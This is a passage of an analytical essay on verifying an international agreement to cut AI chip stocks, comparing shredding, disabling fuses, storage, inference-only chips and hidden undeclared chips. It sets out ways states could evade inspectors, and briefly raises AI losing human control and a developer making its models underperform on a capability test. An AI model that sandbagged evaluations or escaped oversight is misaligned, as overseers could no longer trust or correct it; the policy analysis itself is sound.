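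A replica that can't run would fail the working test. A swap between the test bench and the shredder would be harder to catch, because the serial number, benchmark result and weight would all look right. The bench should therefore be in the same room as the shredder, with a clear view between them and no other exit. Both sides should also be able to take apart the scales, cameras and scanners. Baker lists such equipment checks among the methods nuclear inspectors use against deception. Inspectors could still be bribed, and a government might be able to build a dummy good enough to pass the test.

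### Dead, weak and old chips

Owners may offer the chips they would miss least, and testing whether chips work before shredding them partly addresses this problem. The parties could shred dead chips with the rest but give no credit for them, and credit older models in H100-equivalents. If 2% of the chips in the worked example were dead, about 110 would fail the test each day, so the parties would need a standing rule for failures instead of discussing each one.

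A half-hour test won't reveal that a chip overheats or crashes every few days. An owner with good maintenance records could therefore get rid of its least reliable chips. This would make the real cut smaller than it looks, but probably not by much, since most chips in a working fleet have to be usable.

### Diversion before and after the shredder

A lorry could leave a data centre with real servers and arrive with fakes, or not arrive at all. Inspectors would discover this if they sealed the lorry and tested the servers on arrival, and the missing servers would stay on the register, but by then the real chips may be in a hidden data hall.

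Breaking the chips before they travel would be safer. After the test, a press with hard points over the die and each memory stack could crack them all in seconds and leave the serial number readable. The broken chips could then go to a central shredder, and anyone who stole them on the way would get only scrap. If the million chips were in 50 halls, each hall would have to process about 14 servers a day, which one test bench could do in seven hours. But inspectors would have to work at 50 sites, and the owner may not want foreigners to enter some of them.

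Thieves could also target the residue. A bare logic die is about the size of a large postage stamp and thinner than most coins, so a worker could carry several out in a pocket. Guards would have to search everyone who leaves, and inspectors would have to watch the residue until it reached the furnace.

### Disabling a chip without breaking it

Many processors contain electronic fuses, which a burst of current changes permanently. Manufacturers use them to store identity numbers and switch off faulty sections. Future chips might have a fuse that disables the whole chip, so an owner could retire thousands of them in minutes without opening a server. Scher and colleagues mention remote deactivation as one way for their treaty's executive council to disable chips when it can't verify compliance. Scher and Thiergart describe an enclosure that would destroy the chip inside it if it detected tampering.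 Neither is a tested way to retire existing H100s.

The difficulty of bypassing a blown fuse depends on what the fuse controls. If the chip's start-up code checks the fuse and stops when it is blown, all the computing circuits are still intact. An engineer might make the chip skip that check, for example by disturbing its power supply at the right moment, and the same method could then work on every chip of that model. The manufacturer might also have kept a way to override the fuse for its own testing, and its government could demand access to it.

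A fuse that physically cut a vital power or signal line would be harder to undo. Engineers can sometimes repair such a cut with a focused ion beam, one chip at a time. If each repair took eight hours, 100 machines working day and night would need about 11 months to restore 100,000 chips. It isn't clear that the method would work on wiring as fine as an H100's.

Inspectors can confirm that a disabled chip doesn't start, but this is weak evidence because altered firmware could make a working chip appear dead. Better evidence would be the full design of the fuse circuit and a long trial, like the one suggested for converted chips, in which engineers tried to revive disabled ones. Even if they failed for a year, someone might succeed later. The memory stacks would also still be worth salvaging.

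Inspectors would therefore have to keep counting and guarding disabled chips, as they would stored ones. A permanently disabled chip is useless to its owner, so the other side would have good reason to suspect an owner who refused to have it shredded. Blowing the fuses might still be a useful first step, because it could disable a million chips on the first day, before they could all be shredded.

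### Is destruction easier to verify than permitted use?

Scher and colleagues see two main ways to prevent large-scale training: ensure that nobody has the AI chips, or check what the chips are used for. For chips that an owner hands over, destruction is easier to verify than permitted use. Inspectors must confirm that an object is a working H100 and then that it is in pieces, and they can do both with existing equipment. To verify permitted use, they would have to distinguish allowed computations from forbidden ones for years, which Harack and colleagues judged impossible today.

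Destroying chips would also take less inspection work than storing them for several years. A destruction line with 20 inspectors on duty around the clock would need about 100 people for half a year, or 50 person-years of work. One central store with ten inspectors on duty around the clock would need about the same amount of work every year.

But even a complete record of destroyed chips doesn't show whether other chips were held back. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, but an earlier system that concentrated on declared sites repeatedly missed secret ones. Ownership of AI chips is only partly known. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.

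Undeclared chips matter more after a deep cut. If a country owns 1,000,000 chips, declares 950,000 and destroys 90% of those under flawless supervision, it keeps 95,000 declared chips and 50,000 secret ones. That total of 145,000 is about 53% more than the other side believes it has.

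## What if some chips were never declared?

Every counting rule starts from the baseline declaration. A limit on running chips, a limit on all chips and a weighted count would all miss a chip that its owner left out, and inspectors can't sample a store they have never heard of. Suppose a country leaves out a share h of its chips, then destroys a share r of the chips it did declare. The fraction of its true stock that it keeps is

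(1 − r)(1 − h) + h

The first term is the declared chips that remain after the cut, and the second is the hidden chips, which the cut doesn't affect. If 5% of the stock is hidden, as in the previous section's example, a 90% cut leaves 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.05 = 14.5% of the stock instead of 10%, while a 50% cut leaves 52.5% instead of 50%.

| Cut in declared chips | Left if nothing is hidden | Left if 1% is hidden | Left if 5% is hidden | Left if 10% is hidden |
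|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50.5% | 52.5% | 55% |
| 90% | 10% | 10.9% | 14.5% | 19% |
| 99% | 1% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 10.9% |

The country always keeps at least its hidden share, h, however deep the cut. If the parties could tolerate a remainder one-tenth larger than planned, they could accept a hidden share of 10% with a 50% cut, but only 1.1% with a 90% cut and 0.1% with a 99% cut. Deep cuts therefore need a much more complete baseline.

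Replacing the percentage with a ceiling doesn't help. If the ceiling is 100,000 chips, a country that owns a million and declares 950,000 will destroy 850,000 and still have 150,000, because the 50,000 it never declared are added to the 100,000 it is allowed.

### How many chips there are and who has them

The best public figures come from the research group Epoch AI. Its first global count, in early 2026, was more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and a later one was about 20 million. Koopmanschap and Barten give the later figure as 20.2 million "chips", but the unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google's roughly 5 million H100-equivalents are about 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million in the same unit.

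Inspectors have to find physical chips, and the number of chips that provide a given amount of computing power varies widely by model. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents could be about 43,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips, or about 385,000 of the Siyuan 590, a much slower chip from the Chinese company Cambricon.

The 15.7 million that Epoch AI could trace to their owners make up 78% of the world total. Epoch AI assigns another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a US declaration could begin with the asset records of a few large firms.

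Far fewer chips have a known location. Koopmanschap and Barten put the share at 15%, but that figure is now out of date. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database estimates that by 3 December 2026 the database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The rest isn't necessarily secret, because Epoch AI has looked mostly for large sites, mainly in the United States. It acknowledges that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount.

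The world total is itself uncertain. Most of Epoch AI's intervals for chip sales span about a factor of two. Even for Nvidia, the best-documented seller, Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million Blackwell chips shipped by October 2025, about 15% below the 3 million that the company's chief executive announced. The ownership figures also leave out unsold stock held by Nvidia and other sellers. These estimates are good enough to expose a wildly wrong declaration, but not to confirm one to within 1%.

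### The uncertainty about China

Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei made in 2025 differ by up to a factor of four. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales lists estimates of 200,000 from the US Commerce Department, about 300,000 from Bloomberg, 700,000 from the brokerage Bernstein and 805,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Part of the gap exists because the estimates cover different chips. Bloomberg's covers only one model, the Ascend 910C, and the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. But even for the 910C alone, SemiAnalysis estimates 653,000, more than double Bloomberg's figure.

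SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei had also stockpiled more than 2.9 million processor dies made by TSMC in Taiwan, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. A declaration that listed only finished chips would have left out these dies.

Smuggling makes the count harder. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It bases this figure on two methods. One starts with diverted chips reported in court cases and the press, then scales up to account for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by the likely sales of each. The results, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, but both depend on guesses about how much of the trade outsiders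 can see.

If China's declaration left out that third, a 90% cut would leave it with 40% of its chips. The omission could be accidental. Reselling these chips is legal in China, and some dealers sell only a few hundred at a time, so the government may not know who has all of them.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is more optimistic. He guesses that intelligence agencies could estimate a rival's stock to within 5%, partly because he doesn't expect governments to start hiding chips until fairly late, so ordinary business records would survive. One person who replied to him cited the disagreement over Huawei and doubted that agencies would do better than independent researchers in the next few years, adding that China might reasonably distrust records supplied by American chipmakers.

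Even if Greenblatt is right, a 5% error is small enough for verifying a 50% cut but not a 90% cut. The hidden share could also be larger than the error in the estimate. Suppose an agency's estimate is 5% too low, and the agency accepts any declaration within 5% of that estimate. The owner could then hide almost 10% of its chips without raising suspicion, and a 90% cut to its declared chips would leave it with about 19% of its original total.

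### Finding a secret data centre

Governments would use several methods to look for undeclared sites. The limits below come mainly from Koopmanschap and Barten, and apply to sites that nobody has tried to disguise.

| Method | What it can find | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Cooling equipment, generators and substations | Below about 10,000 H100-equivalents (10 megawatts) |
| Electricity records | A large load that stays level day and night | Ambiguous even at 10,000; hopeless at about 100 |
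| Purchase records | The buyer | No fixed size; fails when buyers resell or use front companies |
| Informants | Anything that staff or suppliers know about | No measured limit, but small sites have fewer staff |
| Challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites) | Chips at a given address | Any size, if inspectors have no address to visit |

Satellites are good at finding sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents because a site of that size fits in a fairly small building but needs large cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. At a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

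The 10,000 limit relies on a single test, in which a software classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Some large sites may also go undetected. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, according to Epoch AI, but one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

Electricity records are of limited use for finding undeclared chips. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have the same steady demand. Inspectors would also need the records from the local utility, and a government hiding a site could tell the utility to falsify them.

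Purchase records are most useful when someone compares them with the chips on site. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but when Nvidia checked the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The comparison did not show where the missing 50,000 had gone, and Epoch AI counts them as alleged rather than proven smuggling.

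Koopmanschap and Barten think other governments couldn't rule out an actively concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A secret site with 10,000 H100s would need about four years to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but it could exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft in less than three days.

### Undeclared chips in crates

The physical methods all detect working data centres. Chips that are switched off draw no power, give off no heat and need no cooling towers. In the earlier example, the 50,000 H100s that the country hid would need about 70 megawatts to run, so they would be fairly easy to find if they all ran at a single site. In storage, they would fit in 125 shipping containers, at 50 servers per container, and no one could use satellite images or electricity readings to tell those containers from ones holding other goods.

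Until someone installs the chips, the search depends on records of their purchase, insurance and transport, and on the people who moved them or now guard them. A warehouse needs far fewer staff than a data centre, so there are fewer possible informants. Published proposals have concentrated on methods suited to working sites. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include satellite surveillance, while only two include financial intelligence and two include detecting illegal chip sales.

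Sensors become useful again once the owner unpacks the chips to use them, because the chips then need halls with power and cooling. Inspectors should therefore watch empty halls that have power, even if every declared chip is accounted for. The owner could instead spread the chips over 50 sites of 1,000 each, which would be too small for satellites to recognise. Slow links between the sites would make a large training run difficult, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect this obstacle to weaken as training methods come to need less communication.

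The hidden chips would also shorten the breakout time. With only its 95,000 declared chips, the country would need 153 days to finish a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the 50,000 hidden chips joined after 30 days, it would need 110:

95,000 × T + 50,000 × (T − 30) = 14.5 million chip-days, so T ≈ 110 days

Other governments would be planning for six more weeks than they actually had.

### Working backwards from production records

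Inspectors could also add up every chip a manufacturer had made, then subtract those that owners had declared, exported or scrapped. Any chips left over would be unaccounted for.

Comparing companies' records could work well for Nvidia's chips, because several companies in different countries handle each one. An owner who wanted to erase 50,000 chips from the records would need all of these companies to alter their books consistently. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip components describes a rough version of this check, which converts estimated chip sales into the wafers, packaging and memory they require and compares the result with estimated supply.

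According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the comparison is uncertain because Nvidia and AMD report their inventories in dollars instead of chips, and because outsiders have to estimate yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. Inspectors could demand unit counts, but a factory could still underreport its yield. If it made a million dies and 85% worked, reporting 80% would hide 50,000 good dies, nearly 6% of its working dies. To prevent this, inspectors would have to watch the testing and count the rejects.

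The method is weaker for chips made in China, where one government could influence most of the companies involved. Factory capacity doesn't set a tight limit either. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that SMIC, Huawei's main Chinese manufacturer, will have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, while Ascend chips will need at most 20,000 in its baseline forecast. Inspectors couldn't tell from capacity alone whether the other 40,000 had become phone chips or AI chips. Memory supplies might give a better limit, since high-bandwidth memory is scarcer in China.

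Governments could improve a future baseline by tracking new chips before they agree to any cuts, and Scher and colleagues recommend starting now. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, chips made before tracking began will be only 16% of the total after two years. If owners had hidden a tenth of those older chips and none of the newer ones, 1.6% of the stock would be hidden. After a 90% cut to its declared chips, the country would keep 11.4% of its stock, compared with 19% if a tenth of the whole stock were hidden.

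### Amnesties, penalties and rewards

Some early declarations will be wrong by accident, and a government that expects punishment for every error has a reason to hide the errors it finds. An agreement could allow corrections without penalty for, say, six months after the first declaration. The amnesty should cover only chips that inspectors haven't already asked about; otherwise owners could wait to declare chips until they were caught. Chips declared late should also face the same cut as those declared on time, so that nobody gains by delaying.

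A Chinese company that declares smuggled chips may expose its suppliers to prosecution in the United States, so the US government might have to promise not to use the declarations in court. Even that promise may not persuade companies to come forward. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, a company that declared 50,000 chips and then lost 90% of them would give up hardware worth $1.4 billion, so governments might have to buy the chips.

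The penalty for not declaring chips has to be larger when companies are less likely to be caught. Epoch AI's median guess is that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of chip smuggling. If the same were true of undeclared chips, a fine would have to exceed three times the chips' value, on top of confiscation, for companies that hide them to lose money on average. At a 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed nine times their value.

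Fines would do little to deter a government that hid chips as a military reserve. The agreement could instead deduct two chips from that government's legal allowance for every hidden chip inspectors found. The draft by Scher and colleagues provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, limited military strikes against a state that is developing superintelligence. But the other side would need to know where to strike, and it may know only that there is a discrepancy in the production records.

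Rewards for informants could help locate hidden chips. If the reward under the agreement were 1% of the hidden chips' value, a guard or driver who revealed the 50,000 chips would receive about $16 million. Informants would also need a safe way to leave the country, probably with their families, because few people would have known about the chips and the government could narrow down who had talked.

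## Should an agreement store, convert or destroy chips?

Hidden chips do the most harm when the honest side has none in storage. A country that destroys 90% of its chips and then discovers its rival's secret reserve can do little except build more. Storing the chips would let the country bring them back into use, but either side could also do this for bad reasons or out of fear. Published plans for limiting AI compute differ largely in how they deal with the dangers of hidden chips and of stored chips returning to use.

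### What the proposals do with existing chips

Scher and colleagues would keep most chips working in monitored sites, where owners could go on running today's models. Their draft agreement reserves destruction for enforcement, so nobody has to destroy a chip that complies. This follows from their aim of stopping dangerous development "while preserving access to current, safe AI applications", which need working chips. They count the loss of future benefits as a drawback of the agreement, which might have to last for decades, and shutting down present uses would add to that loss. Keeping the chips working makes the breakout time much shorter than if governments closed down the chips and the factories, but the draft also restricts research as well as chips.

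Ryan Greenblatt has suggested a much simpler deal, in which each country destroys a fraction of its chips once AI reaches an agreed level of capability. He thinks this is probably worse than a well-run comprehensive agreement, which would let both sides use the chips for safety research or ordinary business. Its advantage is simpler inspection. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, according to Lawfare, has explored the same idea in a post called "Cull the GPUs". (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the family of chips to which the H100 belongs.)

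In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three of the researchers explain that owners would phase out the older chips once the new ones were available in quantity. Some training-capable chips could remain in "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites for declared research. The three leave open whether owners would destroy or store the rest.

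AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, as a stopgap until better rules are ready. For a short pause, this would be cheaper than storing, converting or destroying chips, because the chips would stay where they are and keep earning money. But since nothing physical changes, a company could go back to training almost at once.

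| Proposal | Existing chips | Permitted work | What a cheat would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Stay in monitored sites | Running current models; small training runs | A way round the inspectors |
| Greenblatt | Each side shreds a share | Anything, on the chips that remain | Hidden chips or new ones |
| Hardwired pause | Phased out as inference-only chips replace them | Running approved models; declared research at shared sites | Old chips that escaped the phase-out, or a secret factory |
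| AI Futures Project stopgap | Stay where they are | Serving customers | A change of software |

### How an inference-only chip would work

To train a model, a chip runs data forward through it, works backward to calculate how much each weight (one of the model's internal numbers) contributed to the error, and then adjusts the weights. Inference needs only the forward step. The backward step takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one, and the chip has to keep intermediate results in memory for it. Common training methods also need about 16 bytes of memory per weight, compared with one or two for inference. A chip designed without the circuits and memory for this extra work runs models well but trains them badly. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote the plan, told Nautilus that such chips could also block any model that hadn't passed agreed safety standards.

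A more drastic design builds one model's weights into the silicon. Taalas, a Toronto company, has done this with Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. *Hardwired*, an article about the company, explains that the transistors hold the weights permanently, while a small rewritable memory holds the text in progress and optional adjustments to the model. Software cannot change the weights, which matters more for a treaty than how fast the chip runs. Taalas claims that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (fragments of words) per second for each user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200, on about 200 watts. No independent test had confirmed this when the article appeared.

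Frontier models are much larger. Scher and colleagues put modern models at hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. At the density of Taalas's first chip, which fills an 815-square-millimetre die, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 chips drawing about 25 kilowatts. Such a system looks feasible, since it would fill a cabinet rather than a data centre, but nobody is known to have built one. A newer manufacturing process than Taalas used should fit more weights on each die.

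The commercial obstacle may be harder to overcome than the technical one. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, has agreed to buy Taalas, but analysts quoted in Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* think the chips suit only mature, high-volume work, because each chip goes out of date with its model. Taalas can switch chips to a new model by changing two metal layers, but only before they leave the factory. A pause would remove much of this drawback, since the best permitted model would stay the best for years. But it would also give the companies that own the approved models a lasting hold on the market, which the researchers writing in Mint acknowledge would need regulation.

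The design has also drawn interest outside North America. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), whose authors include researchers at Chinese state institutes and the chip company Cambricon, proposes the same kind of hardware to save energy.

### Could an owner train on inference-only chips?

Scher and Thiergart conclude that some of today's chips sold for inference could be switched to training without much effort, citing a 2023 blog post on training with one such chip, Amazon's Inferentia. Others may be unsuitable for training because they perform their operations in a fixed order. Scher and Thiergart thought it would take one to four years to make chips that were reliably bad at training.

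An owner could also try to train without the backward step, by changing the weights slightly, running the model forward and keeping the change if the answers improve. Any chip that accepts new weights can do this in principle, but a chip with its weights etched into the silicon cannot. For a large model, this method wastes an enormous amount of computing because each trial tests one change out of billions of possible ones.

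Even etched chips could be misused. The rewritable memory on Taalas's chip can hold adapters, small sets of extra numbers that adjust a model's behaviour. An owner could train adapters on a few ordinary chips, then load them onto thousands of etched ones. That wouldn't produce a new frontier model, but it might undo the safety training of an approved one. The approved model could also write training data or search for better algorithms, which someone with a hidden stock of ordinary chips could then use.

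An etched chip nearly meets the strictest test for conversion, because returning to large-scale training would require making new chips. But the plan replaces existing H100s rather than converting them, and the old chips have to run the world's inference until the replacements arrive. Design could take one to four years, and production would add more time. Governments would therefore spend the first part of a ten-year pause depending on checks of what running chips compute, which Harack and colleagues judged impossible today.

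William Fithian, a statistician and another co-author, concedes in Nautilus that the tools are unfinished, but argues that a violation would have to be huge. He estimates that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, which would be hard to pass off as ordinary business. Five months on 100,000 chips is 15 million chip-days, about the same as the 14.5 million in the earlier examples, although Astra's chips were probably faster than H100s.

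The old chips also have to be found. Krueger (2026), another co-author of the plan, claims in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of them. Fithian points out that companies that spend millions of dollars on computers declare them to the tax authorities, since otherwise they lose large deductions. If governments missed 0.1% of 20 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 20,000 would take two years to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but only a day and a half to complete one of 10^24. Epoch AI has traced owners for 78% of the stock and locations for less than half, so the 99.9% figure is a forecast of what governments could do with legal powers that Epoch AI lacks. According to *The Closing Window*, tracking new chips is considerably easier than tracking those already sold. Old chips are thus the weak point of the hardwired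 pause, which is strong on new ones.

### The case for destruction

Destruction gives the longest breakout time. In the running example of a 90% cut, it gives 145 days, compared with 23 days for chips that return from storage in ten days. Inspectors also need to check destruction only once.

Shredding chips may also be a credible signal that a government intends to comply. A government that plans to cheat can promise compliance as easily as an honest one, but shredding would take away the chips it meant to cheat with. Shredding is also expensive for any government, at about $28 billion for 900,000 H100s at 2025 prices.

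Destroying chips sends a signal only about declared chips. A government that shreds 855,000 chips and hides 50,000 loses nearly as much as an honest one and looks just as sincere. Worse, its hidden chips become more valuable as other governments destroy theirs.

Production is the other weak point. Greenblatt's deal is simple because it leaves the factories alone, but for the same reason its effect could wear off within about eight months at current growth rates. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could halt production if they had to, because the supply chain is so narrow. For example, TSMC has no rival of comparable scale in the advanced packaging that frontier chips use. Lithography machines would also be hard to smuggle, since one of ASML's most advanced models fills 20 lorries and three cargo planes, according to Mint. But an agreement that closes or supervises factories in several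 countries would be much more complicated than Greenblatt's. It would need most of the same measures as a comprehensive agreement, which could have limited compute without taking the chips out of use.

### The case for storage

Stored chips earn nothing and lose value every month, which weakens the economic argument that advocates of storage usually start with. Storage preserves only the option of using the chips later. Chips would keep earning income under supervised use, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

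Storing chips makes an agreement easier to accept, because companies keep their property and a government can tell its legislature that it has given up nothing permanently. For the same reason, the rival will give it less credit for the concession. The main benefit of storage is that it can be reversed. If researchers solve the safety problems that led to the agreement, the chips can be used again. If the agreement collapses, neither party has to depend on a supplier that may refuse to sell.

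The value of being able to take chips back out of storage depends on how long the agreement lasts. If new chips keep becoming about 30% more cost-effective each year, then after ten years $2.2 billion would buy as much computing power as $31 billion of stored H100s. The owner would have paid for a decade of guards and dehumidifiers to keep hardware that it could replace for 7% of its original price. Stored chips would keep most of their value during a pause of a year or two, or during a longer pause that also stopped the development of training-capable chips, because nothing better would be for sale. A ten-year pause of that kind could therefore make old H100s more valuable than they would otherwise be, and so more tempting to hide.

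The most serious objection to storing chips is that ending the agreement is itself dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares idle chips to fuel. Forethought worries that if a shortage of computing power would otherwise have kept AI progress gradual, the large stock left unused by an agreement could enable a fast intelligence explosion, with AI systems improving their successors faster than people could check them.

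*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) works out a related case, a lab that pauses while its supply of compute keeps growing. If compute grows at rate γ and the pause starts at time z and lasts for δ, the research capacity that the lab forgoes is

e^(γ(z + δ)) − e^(γz)

During the pause, the lab spends extra time with a model that already carries some risk. Afterwards it has more compute than when it stopped, so it gets through the later milestones faster and spends less time exposed to danger at each one. In the paper's example, the two effects balance if the pause starts at month 12.8, and a later pause raises total risk. The finding that early pauses help assumes that the danger of each step grows at most in proportion to speed. If it grows faster than that, the rapid progress after the pause could cancel the benefit.

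Governments could make the leap less sudden by agreeing to release the chips gradually, for instance a tenth of the stock each month. This would work if the agreement ended as planned, but not if it broke down, because nobody would be following the schedule.

*AI Breakout Time*, which proposes a pause designed around breakout time, takes the 2015 Iran deal as its precedent and argues that the deal failed for reasons largely unrelated to its design. That may well be right, but designers can't choose why an agreement will end, and restoration time matters most when it ends without warning for political reasons.

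### The restart race

The economist Thomas Schelling described the nuclear version of this problem in a 2009 essay in the journal *Daedalus*, "A World without Nuclear Weapons?". He imagined that governments had dismantled every bomb, but a dozen or so countries had plans to rebuild at short notice. They would rehearse these plans and pick targets for strikes on each other's rebuilding plants. In any serious crisis, each would fear that another had already started rebuilding. The first to finish a few bombs could threaten or attack the rest, so every crisis would become a nuclear crisis. Schelling doubted that this would be safer than a world where a few countries kept bombs that could survive an attack.

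Other writers, including Jonathan Schell, saw the ability to rebuild as the solution. In the 1990s the American analyst Michael Mazarr and others developed the idea into a proposal for "virtual nuclear arsenals", under which states would ban assembled weapons but keep the parts and the skills to assemble them. A state that broke the ban would have a monopoly only until its rivals had reassembled their own weapons. Those on Schelling's side of the debate think that even a short monopoly could be decisive.

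A small model makes the disagreement more exact. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability p that its rival is about to restart. If the government restarts and the rival doesn't, it loses a, the value of the pause it has wrecked minus whatever it gains by being first. If both restart, it loses c. If it waits while the rival restarts, it loses L. Restarting has the smaller expected loss when

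pL > pc + (1 − p)a, so p > a ÷ (a + L − c)

With invented values of 10 for a, 20 for c and 100 for L, the government should restart once it thinks the chance of a rival restarting is above 11%. If the loss from being late is only 40, the threshold rises to 33%. An agreement can therefore withstand rumours fairly well if its members value the pause and would lose little by being late, but it is very fragile otherwise.

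Slowing restoration doesn't by itself shrink the lead of the side that restarts first. If both sides need the same time to restore their chips, and one notices the other's restart three days late, it finishes three days behind, whether restoration takes ten days or 120. Unequal restoration times can create a much larger gap. After a 90% cut, if one country needed ten days to restore its chips and the other needed 90, the slower one would finish the usual run about ten weeks later, even if both decided to restart on the same day. Matching the two sides' storage conditions may therefore matter more for stability than making restoration slow, though a slow restart does leave more time to talk.

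The choice between storage and destruction also changes what a cheat can gain. Suppose that two countries each own a million chips and both agree to a 90% cut. One hides 50,000 and runs them secretly for 60 days towards the usual run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Then its rival finds out, and both put everything they have into finishing that run. (As before, the sums let a run absorb new chips halfway through.)

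| | The 90% was destroyed | The 90% is in storage and returns in 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Cheat finishes | Day 139 | Day 80 |
| Rival finishes | Day 205 | Day 83 |
| Time to stop the cheat after discovery | 79 days | 20 days |
| Cheat's lead over its rival | 66 days | About 3 days |

Destruction gives the world four times as long to stop the cheat, while storage removes nearly all of the cheat's advantage. Removing that advantage should appeal to a government that mainly fears its rival, because a rival has little reason to cheat for a three-day lead. It should not reassure a government that mainly fears the AI itself, because building a second dangerous model three days after the first would not remove the danger. I suspect much of the disagreement over storage depends on which of these fears a person starts with.

 

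Some of Schelling's worries apply directly to chips. Governments would draw up restart plans, and a crisis over Taiwan, for example, would make lorries near a storage site look suspicious. A pre-emptive attack on stored chips might even be easier than one on bombs, because each side would have given the inspectors the locations of its stores.

Other parts of the argument fit less well. The military value of a somewhat better model is far harder to predict than a bomb's effect on a city. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the American ones, and both countries have so far tolerated that gap. But a lead of a few weeks could matter a great deal if AI systems come to automate AI research.

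AI developers who fall behind can also narrow the gap by copying the leaders, help that a country rebuilding bombs would not get. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice their present gap, if they couldn't learn from American models and methods.

Unlike rebuilding a bomb, restarting AI development may also endanger the country that does it, because that country could lose control of the AI. A government that takes this risk seriously has less reason to restart, which raises *a* in the model and makes the pause more stable. The risk has no such effect on a government that dismisses it.

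Finally, Schelling imagined a world with no bombs, whereas every proposal here leaves some chips running. If enough chips are running, a government in a hurry can use those instead of taking others out of storage.

### Mixed designs

Negotiators could start by having both sides store chips and then destroy them in stages. Both sides would put 90% of their declared chips in storage within a few months, then shred them in matched batches while inspectors improved the baseline. Early mistakes would still be reversible, and the deepest cuts would come only after the search for hidden chips had made progress. If each batch were 10% of what a country still had, the side that went first would never be more than 10% behind. A 90% cut would take 22 batches of that size, or 11 batches of 20%.

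The later stages may never happen. North Korea's 1994 agreement collapsed when its plants had been frozen but not yet dismantled. An agreement could guard against this by granting a benefit, such as permission to run more chips for inference, only after each batch is destroyed. Greenblatt's version would instead destroy the chips once AI reached a certain level of capability, so they would be spared if progress stalled before then. But the two sides would have to agree on a test, and a developer close to the threshold would have a reason to make its models do badly on it.

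Another design would destroy only the newest chips. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, chips less than two years old make up about 84% of its computing power. Destroying them would come close to a 90% cut and leave the older chips for hospitals, universities and ordinary business. The newest chips also have the most recent sales records, which would make them easier to find, and owners couldn't meet their quota with hardware they were about to scrap. But companies would lose their most valuable property, often before they had paid for it. The remaining chips would use more electricity for the same work, and they could still train models.

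Joint control would keep the chips but give each side power over the other's. Plan A relies on this arrangement, under the name "mutually assured compute destruction". As Forethought describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, next to China. Its chips would stop unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from China. China's data centres would be in Canada and would depend on messages from the United States. If either side detected a breach, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centres.

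This arrangement keeps the income from the chips and threatens destruction only after a breach, so in theory it combines the main advantages of both approaches. It also addresses the restart race, because a country that cheats can expect to lose its chips before it finishes. But the largest data centres take up to two years to build, and moving nearly all of them abroad would take longer than a crisis is likely to allow. A false alarm could destroy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of hardware. Each government would also have to give its rival the power to disable a large part of its economy, which would be hard to accept for two countries that can't yet agree on any limits.

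Matched storage in a neutral country would be more modest. Each side would deposit the same number of H100-equivalents, under the same conditions and at the same distance from the nearest suitable data hall, and neither could withdraw any without the other's knowledge. Restoration times would be equal, so neither side would have to fear that the other could restore its chips faster. Matched storage would be expensive, and it would work best between countries with similar stocks, which the United States and China don't have.

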